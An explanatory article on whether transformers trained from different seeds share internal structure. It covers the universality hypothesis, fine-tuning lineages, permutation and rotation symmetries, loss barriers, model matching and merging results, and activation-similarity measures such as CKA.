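# Do transformers trained from scratch share internal structure, or only those fine-tuned from a common parent?

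## What would it mean for two transformers to share internal structure?

Nearly every current large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer combines a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Two transformers often give much the same answers, and researchers have long asked whether they also work the same way inside. When they do, training may have led both models to the same solution from different starting points, or both may be slightly modified copies of one earlier model, which would make the similarity unsurprising.

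### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in its embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because retraining it takes little compute, the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers.

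Attention heads move information between tokens, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer. A head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head copies from. They turn each token's stream into a query vector and a key vector. For each token, the head takes the dot product of the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and converts the results into proportions that sum to one. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies. The value matrix turns each token's stream into a value vector. The head averages the value vectors in those proportions, and the output matrix converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the token's stream.

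The rest of a layer consists of feed-forward neurons, which work on one token at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

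All these matrices are weights, which stay the same whatever the input text. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally for a given input, including the residual stream, the attention proportions, and how strongly each neuron responds. Comparing two models' weights requires only their files, but comparing their activations requires running both models on the same text, and the result can depend on the text.

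### How two models can be related

Training from scratch starts from random weights, which the software typically draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Each training step then calculates how each weight affects the prediction error (the loss) and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every step. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run, usually both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed leads to different final weights.

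Pretraining is the long first training run on a broad mass of text. Few people can afford it, so most take a pretrained model, the parent, and fine-tune it, which means training its weights further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The difference between the resulting child's weights and the parent's is called the update. A LoRA adapter stores an update compactly. For each weight matrix it changes, it holds two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to the parent's matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter has about 131,000.

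Two models of the same architecture can therefore stand in several relations, and a likeness between them has different possible sources in each.

| Relation | Starting weights | Data | Where a likeness could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed | Same random weights | Same, in the same order | The runs are repeats of each other |
| Same initialisation, other data | Same random weights | Different | The random start, the architecture, whatever the datasets have in common |
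| Same data, another initialisation | Different random weights | Same | The data, the architecture, the training recipe |
| Both different | Different random weights | Different | The architecture, the recipe, whatever the datasets have in common |
| Parent and child | The child starts from the parent's trained weights | The child gets further data | Inheritance |
| Two children of one parent | Same trained weights | Same or different further data | Inheritance, plus anything both learned afterwards |

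Only models trained separately from different random initial weights can show that training converges on a solution by itself. The models may have seen the same data or different data.

Two models with the same architecture or brand do not necessarily have a common parent. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) sorts models into Model Trees, each consisting of a root model and all models fine-tuned from it or from its descendants. The image models DINO and MAE use the same vision-transformer architecture but have different roots, so they belong to different trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. It treats two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights, as separate families because each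 is available as a base model.

### Levels of agreement

The coarsest way to compare two models is to give both the same text and see whether they make the same predictions. The most literal way is to compare their raw weights entry by entry, such as row 5, column 9 of a matrix in one model with the same position in the corresponding matrix of the other.

If you copy a network and shuffle the neurons within its hidden layers, the copy's outputs will be identical to the original's, but its raw weights will hardly match. This is possible because, as Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with the weights attached to them, doesn't change what the network computes. A change to the weights that leaves every output the same is called a function-preserving transformation. Because of such transformations,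 researchers also compare weights after matching, which means first rearranging one model so that its parts line up with the other's.

Two models can also be compared by their activations. Their activation geometry agrees if they space out the same inputs in the same way. For example, if "Paris" and "London" lie close together in one model's residual stream and "banana" lies far from both, the same should hold in the other. This kind of agreement doesn't depend on which neuron does what. A stricter test is whether individual components have counterparts, such as a neuron in the second model that responds to the same inputs as a given neuron in the first, or a head with the same attention pattern.

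Features are less tied to individual units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of neurons. In a language model, activity along one such direction might be stronger when the text is in French. A feature can be spread over many neurons, so two models may share it without sharing any neurons. Finally, two models may share an algorithm, the series of steps that leads from input to answer. Researchers look for algorithms in circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them.

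Two networks can run the same algorithm on different features, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, give a clear case. They trained small networks, transformers among them, on exact mathematical operations and then worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations. One of the tasks was addition modulo 113, which is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. For some whole number k, the network represents the inputs a and b as the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, stored as sines and cosines. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle. It then scores each candidate answer c by

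2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is largest exactly when c is the right answer. Any k from 1 to 56 will work, and a network can use several at once. Imagine, then, one network that uses 3 and 20 and another that uses 11 and 47. Both get every sum right, by the same algorithm. But the first contains a feature for the cosine of 2π·3a/113, and the second has nothing that corresponds to it.

Across seven tasks of the same family, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks all learned one algorithm, but the particular ingredients it used varied from seed to seed. These tasks lend themselves to that result because the mathematics of each one allows several workable ingredients. It is unclear whether English offers a comparable set of options.

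### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks arrive at the same internals. Olah and colleagues stated it in 2020 as the last of three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, came from image classifiers, none of them transformers. In four architectures, they had found neurons that detect curves and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse detail. They also pointed out a problem that later work has had to deal with. A high correlation between two neurons does not prove that they represent the same thing, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same pictures.

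Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, any two models with similar training develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The networks they studied fit the weak form and are evidence against the strong one.

*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of computer code, reports that the same concepts get circuits in both of the models it compares, but at different depths and built up differently over the layers. With only two models, the difference could come from data, architecture or initialisation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that in small transformers, of up to 70 million weights, the feature directions of two models trained from different seeds agree only after one model's activations are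 rotated to fit the other's. On that view, whether two models have "the same" features depends on which transformations are allowed. Simon and colleagues, surveying neural networks in general, see a broad trend towards similar representations across initialisations and architectures, but add that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the similarity measure.

The answer matters most to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what neural networks compute internally. This work is slow, and Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. If universality held in its strongest sense, that effort would produce a kind of periodic table of features that researchers could use for each new model. If it were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Bali and colleagues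 raise a concern about medicine. Suppose a team trains a model on data about a disease and finds a circuit that seems to explain its diagnoses. If the circuit disappears when the team retrains the model with another seed, it may be an accident of the initialisation and have no bearing on the biology.

Findings about one model can hold for another without universality, though. When a circuit found in one of Meta's Llama models also appears in a fine-tuned copy, the simplest explanation is that the copy inherited it.

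### A few parents, very many children

People who want to compare hundreds of models may download them from a collection in which most models are related to others. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 Hugging Face models with known pretraining and found that 20 Model Trees contained half of them. The 196 trees with at least 100 models contained more than 70%. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise observes that, in practice, pretraining and fine-tuning often rely on very few models and recipes.

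The popular parents have changed since then. Lambert and Brand (2026) report in *The ATOM Report* that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By then, Llama's share had fallen from a peak of 44% to 11%. They counted models with more than five downloads whose uploaders had tagged a parent from a list of about 1,500 leading open models, and excluded files merely repackaged to run locally. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*.

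However, counts by brand overstate how closely models are related. Qwen comprises dozens of models, and derivatives of two Qwen models of different sizes may have inherited none of the same weights. Missing tags lead to the opposite error because they hide real relatives. Horwitz and colleagues counted by tree instead and still found heavy concentration.

They also tested whether common ancestry makes much difference, using small convolutional image networks instead of transformers. They trained 500 networks from separate random initialisations and another 500 from one shared starting point, a network that had made a single pass through images of other classes. Each network learned to recognise 25 classes out of a pool of 50. They then trained a linear classifier to identify, from a network's weights alone, which classes the network had learned. Its accuracy was 0.844 for networks with the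 shared start and 0.502, no better than chance, for the others. A follow-up suggests that this difference came from sharing a start, not from the extra training itself. When the researchers added networks from other pretrained starting points to the classifier's training set, its accuracy on the original shared-start group fell to between 0.69 and 0.75.

A thousand models descended from one parent provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations, because any similarity among them may be inherited. For example, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that combinations of a small, shared set of directions can approximate the weights of many different networks. But their collection of over 1,200 models includes 500 LoRA adapters for a single parent, Mistral-7B, and whatever those adapters have in common may come from that parent.

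The clean alternative is to train the models oneself from different seeds, but cost limits how many large models can be trained this way. Bali and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs but only five of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, has 671 billion. Rival companies each pretrain their own models of that size, but these tend to differ in data, architecture and initialisation all at once.

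## Why do the weights of separately trained transformers look unrelated, and can they be matched?

Suppose two tiny networks, A and B, each turn a number x into another number using two hidden ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), so it computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value |x|. For example, x = 3 gives 3 + 0, and x = −3 gives 0 + 3. Network B has input weights (−1, 1) and the same output weights, so it also computes |x|, but with the two neurons in the opposite order.

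Swapping B's two neurons makes B identical to A, but the raw weights of the two networks look like opposites. The cosine of two lists of numbers measures how well they agree. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For A's and B's input weights, it is −1. Averaging the two networks gives input weights of (0, 0), so the resulting network outputs 0 whatever x is.

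Two transformers trained from different seeds present much the same problem, except that nobody knows in advance which neurons to swap. Their initial weight matrices are drawn independently at random, and large random matrices are almost perpendicular. For two 768 by 3,072 matrices, the cosine similarity is typically within about 0.001 of zero. Training then moves each model away from its starting point, but the loss doesn't depend on whether neuron 17 does the same job in both models. The raw weights would therefore look unrelated whether or not the models had learned the same thing, so low similarity between them is very weak evidence of a real difference.

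### Which changes leave a transformer's outputs alone?

Reordering neurons works in a transformer just as it does in the |x| example. Treating vectors as rows, write a feed-forward layer as

FF(x) = φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

where φ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W₁ with W₁P, b₁ with b₁P and W₂ with PᵀW₂ changes nothing in the output, because Pᵀ undoes the reordering. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and the number of possible orders is more than 9,000 digits long. Many newer models have gated layers, in which one signal multiplies another. There, as Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out, one can also scale a neuron's ungated signal by any nonzero number and divide its output weights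 by the same number.

Attention heads have no natural order either, since a layer simply adds up their outputs. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small can stand in about 479 million orders. Each head also has some freedom inside it. Its query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, and the product becomes

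W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

With single numbers instead of matrices, this would be like replacing 2 × 3 with 1 × 6. Similarly, one can replace W_V with W_V N and W_O with N⁻¹W_O, for any invertible N. In GPT-2 small, M and N each have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which one can choose almost freely for every head.

Most current models have less freedom than this in their queries and keys because of how they encode word order. With rotary position encoding, the model rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The score between tokens at positions m and n then contains the product W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance m − n. M now cancels only if it commutes with every such R (MR = RM). In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show that M can still rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates that the encoding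 rotates together. For a head with 64 coordinates, that leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The value-output product keeps all its freedom. They also prove that, apart from degenerate cases, any two such attention layers that compute the same function differ only by these changes and a reordering of heads. They know of no comparable proof that covers all the layers of a deep model together.

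One further change affects the whole model at once. Before each block of a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step scales the stream's vector to a standard size. In the simplest version, RMSNorm, the step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation G doesn't change a vector's length, so

RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G.

One can therefore rotate the entire stream by an orthogonal matrix G, which may include a reflection, provided that every matrix that writes to the stream applies G and every matrix that reads from it undoes G. All layers must use the same G because they share the stream. For a stream of 768 entries, G has 294,528 free parameters.

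Real normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which conflicts with a rotation that mixes coordinates. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. One can remove both obstacles without changing what the model computes, by multiplying the gains into the next matrix and building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The rotation can then be applied. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) credits Ashkboos and colleagues (2024) with this observation.

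### Does training prefer some rotations?

All orientations of the stream are equally good for a finished model, but the usual training methods don't treat them equally. Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If you rotate a model, the gradients mix across coordinates and the divisors change, so Adam's next step is not the rotated version of the step it would have taken on the original model. The learned gains also act on one coordinate at a time during training, even if you fold them away afterwards.

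Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, describe a related difference between optimisers. If AdamW, a variant of Adam, converges, no single weight in the solution exceeds a certain size. Rotating a matrix can push a weight past that limit. Muon, a newer optimiser, instead limits how much a matrix can stretch any vector, and rotation doesn't change that amount.

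So Adam and the gains make the coordinate axes special. But they don't determine which axis carries which information, because reordering the axes or flipping their signs changes neither the largest weight nor how Adam behaves. If the pull towards the axes were very strong, two separately trained models should differ by little more than a reordering of the stream's coordinates. We can use Theus and colleagues' experiments, described below, to test this.

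### The straight line between two models

To find out whether two models' weights are compatible, researchers usually mix them. They take λ parts of one model's weights, θ_A, and 1 − λ parts of the other's, θ_B, and measure the loss L of the mixture for values of λ from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is

max over λ of { L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)] }.

The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the interpolation between the two models' losses. If the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity. In the |x| example, a mixture of A and B outputs |2λ − 1| times the right answer. With squared error and inputs of 1 and −1, the barrier is 1 (at the midpoint) before the swap and 0 after it.

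For language models, a barrier of b means that the mixture's perplexity is up to e^b times as high as the models' own. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. A barrier of 0.1 therefore raises perplexity by up to about 10%, and a barrier of 4 multiplies it by up to about 55. Models fine-tuned from one parent often have low barriers without any matching, but separately trained models of ordinary width almost never do.

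### Three ways to match

Weight matching needs no data, only the two models' files. Theus and colleagues' version for transformers has five steps.

1. Fold the normalisation gains of both models into the neighbouring matrices.
2. Stack all the matrices of each model that read from or write to the residual stream, and call the stacks R_A and R_B. Find the rotation O that minimises ‖R_A − R_B O‖², the summed squared differences. This has an exact solution, which comes from a singular value decomposition of R_Bᵀ R_A.
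3. For each head in A and each head in B, add up the squared differences between their query-key products and between their value-output products. Comparing the products avoids the arbitrary choice of M and N. A standard assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of heads with the lowest total.
4. Pair the neurons of each layer so that their incoming and outgoing weights agree as well as possible.
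5. Repeat, because the best rotation depends on the pairings and the best pairings depend on the rotation.

Finding the best permutations for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the result is an approximation. For Theus and colleagues' image models, the barrier stopped falling after about five rounds.

Activation matching requires input data but no task. Researchers run both models on the same inputs, record how strongly each neuron responds, and pair the neurons across the two models whose responses match most closely.

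Learned matching uses the training loss to choose how to transform B. Theus and colleagues start from the result of weight matching. At each step, they draw a λ between 0.4 and 0.6, mix A with the transformed B, and measure the mixture's training loss on a batch. They then adjust the transformation to lower this loss and force it back to a true permutation or rotation. The procedure doesn't train the weights of A or B, and B's outputs stay the same throughout. But it does select the transformation that makes the mixture good at the task, from a huge number that are equally valid for B.

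### From wide image classifiers to small transformers

This line of work began with image classifiers. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, in sufficiently wide networks, reordering neurons is enough to remove the barrier between almost any two training runs. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gave the conjecture its best-known support. It tested ResNet-20, a convolutional network, at several widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. At the standard width, a barrier remained after matching, but it fell to zero as the networks got wider. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) put the required width at 32 times the standard. Ainsworth and colleagues thought that, for the thinner networks, either their search had missed the right permutation or matching required more than reordering neurons.

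The second explanation turned out to be important for transformers. In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) took separately trained copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, and paired units whose activations were correlated. According to Theus and colleagues, this lowered the barriers compared with plain averaging but did not remove them.

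Theus and colleagues then added the rotation of the residual stream. They trained small six-layer, eight-head vision transformers (ViTs), which treat patches of an image as tokens, from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They also trained two GPT-2-style language models from scratch on BookCorpus, a collection of books, each with six layers and a residual stream of 512 entries. The table gives the loss barriers.

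| Method | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream coordinates only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier disappeared completely for the image models. A noticeable barrier of 0.41 remained for the language models, which means a perplexity about 1.5 times that of the endpoints, compared with 77 times under plain averaging.

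The last two rows bear on the question about Adam. If the two models used the same axes in a different order, reordering the coordinates would have worked about as well as rotating them, but it worked less well on all three datasets. Any bias toward the coordinate axes from Adam and the gains is therefore too weak to make separately trained models agree after reordering alone. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* similarly finds that feature directions from different seeds agree only after a rotation.

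For these small models, most of the alignment came from a similarity already present in the weights, not from fitting on the task loss. Weight matching, which uses neither data nor loss, removed nearly four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 barrier and almost two-thirds of the language models' barrier. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching then left the pairings of heads and neurons essentially unchanged. It changed the rotation more, mostly by angles of up to 45 degrees, which they call minor. That seems a little generous for a change in many directions at once, but it was clearly a refinement of the earlier match. Learned matching removed the barrier after one or two passes through the data when it started from weight matching, but a barrier remained even after 15 passes when it did not.

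Models of different widths can also be matched to some extent. A rotation matrix can be rectangular, so it can place a stream of 256 entries inside one of 512 without changing what the smaller model computes. Theus and colleagues matched ViTs of these two widths. On the path between the two models, the loss rose noticeably near the smaller one, but there was no barrier on the part towards the larger one.

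Zhang and colleagues repeated the language experiment on a larger scale, with models of about 30 million weights, five text datasets and five seeds. Straight-line barriers ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 between models trained with AdamW (0.34 on BookCorpus) and from 0.18 to 0.43 between models trained with Muon. The result of Theus and colleagues was evidently not an accident of one pair. Zhang and colleagues reduced the barriers to about 0.05 by letting the path bend once in the middle. However, the bend point is a third full set of weights, which they trained to lower the barrier, so this result is weaker evidence of how alike the two original models are.

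Tran and colleagues had less success without using the task loss. They re-randomised parts of a trained transformer, trained only those parts, and matched the resulting models with a data-free method that used the full freedom inside each head. When they re-randomised only the first attention layer, the barrier reliably vanished, but the two models still shared all their other layers, so they were closely related. When they re-randomised all the attention and feed-forward blocks, low barriers appeared only on small datasets. They found no low barriers on ImageNet (a large image collection) or three larger text datasets, including WikiText-103, despite trying many head orders and seeds.

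They suggest that larger models and datasets may make the loss landscape too complex for this kind of connection. Their method may also have missed a match that exists, for example because the procedure they describe has no step that rotates the residual stream. They acknowledge that there is generally no way to certify that a match is the best one, so a failed search can't prove that no good match exists.

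### Matching models with billions of weights

The largest models matched in this literature have about seven billion weights. Li and Shen applied an extended form of learned matching to pairs of released models with the same architecture. They fitted the changes inside the attention heads as well as the rotation, and they transformed both models in a pair instead of only one. Most of their pairs come from Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI. In each of these, one model had trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version with duplicates removed. The models in another pair, from Hugging Face, had trained on two different collections. OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

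| Pair | Barrier without matching | After weight matching | After learned matching of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | not reported | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8B | 7.50 | not reported | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 |

After matching, the midpoint between the two Pythia-6.9B models has a perplexity of 15.7 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with about 13 for the models themselves. Without matching, the midpoint's perplexity is 558. OLMo-7B is about the same size, but its midpoint has a perplexity of 52, more than four times as high as either endpoint's. Size alone therefore doesn't decide the outcome, and Li and Shen mention training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation as other possible factors.

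Transforming both models instead of one lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18. Li and Shen prove that any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one model, so transforming both only made the search easier. Every barrier in this literature is therefore an upper limit that depends partly on how good the search was, and a better search might still lower OLMo's.

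These results are harder to interpret than those for the small models. Weight matching alone achieved almost nothing for ViTs trained on ImageNet or for Pythia-1B, whose barrier rose slightly from 4.60 to 4.75. The weights may still have had something in common, because the learned procedure kept the pairings of heads and neurons that weight matching had found, and a mixture of two models' weights can remain useless until the last serious misalignment is gone. But nearly all of the measured improvement appeared only after Li and Shen fitted the transformations to the loss on WikiText, the same dataset on which they then measured the barrier.

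For Pythia-6.9B, that fitting involved about 8 million free numbers in the rotation and another 17 million in the changes inside the value-output products, not counting those for the queries and keys. Li and Shen fitted these on roughly 160 million tokens of text. The adjustments couldn't change what either model computes by itself, but they could make mixtures of the two better at predicting Wikipedia, and apparently they did. A mixture of nine parts of one Pythia-6.9B and one part of the other has a perplexity of about 9.7, compared with 13 for either model alone. Without matching, the same mixtures do worse than the original models.

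The second model has in effect become a small correction that adapts the first to WikiText. This also makes the barrier look lower, because it is defined by comparing adapted mixtures with unadapted endpoints. Measured from the nearby value of 9.7 instead, the rise to the midpoint is 0.48 rather than 0.18.

The mixtures do worse than the original Pythia-1B on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original gets 83.9% right, the matched mixture 64.4% and the unmatched mixture 35.5%. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do something, the original gets 71%, the matched mixture 56.4% and the unmatched one 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Li and Shen attribute the gap partly to the limited amount of text they used for fitting, which is plausible. So far, though, matching gives a low barrier on Wikipedia text, but the mixture still loses much of what the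 two models could do.

It is also unclear whether the Pythia pairs were separately trained in the strict sense, because Li and Shen call them independently trained but don't report whether their initial weights differed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that several Pythia-160M models released as having their own initial weights actually had the same initialisation and data order as the original. That check covered other Pythia models, so it doesn't settle whether Li and Shen's pairs started from different weights.

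High barriers before matching don't settle whether two networks share internal structure either. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) notes that copies of one network trained separately from the same starting point usually have large barriers between them too. The copies avoid this only if they also share an early stretch of training, about 3% of the run for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Researchers have successfully matched language models they trained themselves from different seeds, but only up to some tens of millions of weights.

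### Does a low barrier mean the same computation?

Li and Shen interpret their results as a sign that separate training runs converge to functionally similar solutions in one structured region of weight space. If matching made two models identical, the barrier between them would be zero, but a zero barrier doesn't imply that the models are identical, as a wider version of the |x| example shows.

Suppose networks A and B each have four neurons. A has input weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and output weights (1, 1, 0, 0), so it uses only the first two. B has input weights (0, 0, 1, −1) and output weights (0, 0, 1, 1), so it uses only the last two. Both compute |x|, but they have no used neurons in common. Averaging their weights gives a network that computes ½|x|, which is half the correct output. That would be good enough for a classifier, because halving all the scores doesn't change which class comes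 first. If B's output weights were (0, 0, 1, −1) instead, B would compute x, and adding the two networks' weights would give a network that computes |x| + x, with neither computation interfering with the other.

Something similar happens in real image classifiers. Ito, Yamada and colleagues trained pairs of very wide networks and averaged them without any matching. After they rescaled the outputs, the barriers were close to zero. For VGG-11, a convolutional network, at 16 times its usual width, the barrier was 0.066, and weight matching raised it to 0.177. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging did little harm. In networks this wide, the average behaves like an ensemble, which combines the two models' separate outputs, and this doesn't depend on their neurons being well matched.

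*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) chooses the order of neurons so that each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other network's activations. For VGG-11 at its normal width on CIFAR-10, the average of two networks aligned this way classified 87.1% of test images correctly, about the same as the originals' 86.7%. Weight matching, which makes the networks as similar as possible, reached 80.4%.

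The method even worked for networks that had learned different things. The researchers trained one ResNet-20 (at 16 times the usual width) on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the remaining five, each with five outputs, and added the weights after reordering. The merged network scored 83.3% on the combined test images, compared with 79.5% from averaging the two models' outputs. A successful merge after matching therefore does not prove that two models do the same thing internally.

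Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai have not yet tried their method on transformers, so it is not certain that this undermines the transformer results. The weight-matching figures for small models probably do reflect similarity, since that procedure looks for it, and earlier analyses of image networks attribute its success to similar functions in the hidden layers. A barrier that falls by four-fifths under weight matching is decent evidence that the two ViTs had learned similar layers. Learned matching is harder to interpret, because it rewards any transformation that lowers the loss, including one that only stops the two models from interfering with each other. The losses and accuracies that Li and Shen report can't distinguish this from similarity, which would require checking whether the matched layers of the two models respond alike to the same inputs.

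Even genuine matches between pairs of networks would not establish the universality hypothesis. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that any two networks can be connected by some permutation, possibly a different one for each pair. The stronger claim is that each network has a single permutation that connects it to all the others at once, as one would expect if training kept finding the same solution in a different order. They argue that the earlier evidence supports only the weaker claim. In their experiments, aligning two networks with a third reduced the barrier between the first two, and more so in wider networks. They present this as the first evidence for the stronger claim.

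Learning the matching from the task loss may be a disadvantage here. Theus and colleagues cite an analysis in which weight matching carries over from one pair of models to another better than loss-based methods, which can overfit to the two models being matched. Their own experiments, like Li and Shen's, matched transformers only two at a time.

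## Do separately trained transformers arrange their inputs in the same geometry?

Rotating a transformer's residual stream changes almost every number but keeps the distances between its vectors the same. Suppose one model has the vectors (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4) for "Paris", "London" and "banana". A quarter turn moves them to (0, 3), (−1, 3) and (−4, 0). "Paris" and "London" are still 1 apart, and "Paris" and "banana" are still 5 apart.

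Researchers can therefore compare the activation geometry of two models without first aligning them, even if the models differ in width, depth and architecture. These comparisons also show whether the layers of two models respond similarly to the same inputs, which loss barriers do not measure.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Take n inputs and one layer from each model. Let X be the matrix of the first model's activations, with a row for each input, and let Y be the second model's. Subtracting each column's average gives X_c and Y_c. The matrix K = X_c X_cᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and L = Y_c Y_cᵀ contains the same for the second. These dot products determine all the distances. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between K and L, with each treated as one long list of numbers:

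CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if you rotate one model's activations, shift them all by the same vector or multiply them all by the same number. That suits the residual stream, which one can rotate freely. It suits the inside of an attention head less well, because the invertible changes that GPT-2's queries and keys allow alter the distances between queries but not the head's output.

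CKA mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. A direction with ten times the spread of another contributes 100 times as much to the dot products and 10,000 times as much to the sums of squares. Two models that arrange inputs similarly along one such direction, perhaps one that tracks the length of the text, can score close to 1 even if they differ in nearly every other direction.

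Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k inputs closest to it in the first model and N_Y(i) the k closest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The score depends only on which inputs are the k nearest, not on their order or distance. If two models both put cities next to cities and fruit next to fruit, their overlap could be perfect even if the two groups almost touch in one model and are far apart in the other.

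### What would unrelated models score?

Two models with nothing in common can reach a CKA of 0.8, a score that seems to indicate strong agreement. For example, every activation in both could be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, with both layers having width p. Omitting the centring keeps the arithmetic short and makes little difference here.

Each diagonal entry of K is an input's dot product with itself, a sum of p squares that comes to about p. Each of the other entries averages zero, and its square averages p. K has n diagonal entries and about n² others, so its squared entries add up to about np² + n²p, and so do those of L. In the sum of the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the off-diagonal terms cancel on average and the diagonal contributes np². Therefore

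CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p).

Two unrelated models of width 1,000 get a similarity score of 0.5 when compared on 1,000 inputs. At a width of 4,000, the score rises to 0.8. These scores come entirely from the diagonals of the models' similarity matrices, where each input is compared with itself and so matches in both models. With 100,000 inputs, the score at width 4,000 drops to about 0.04.

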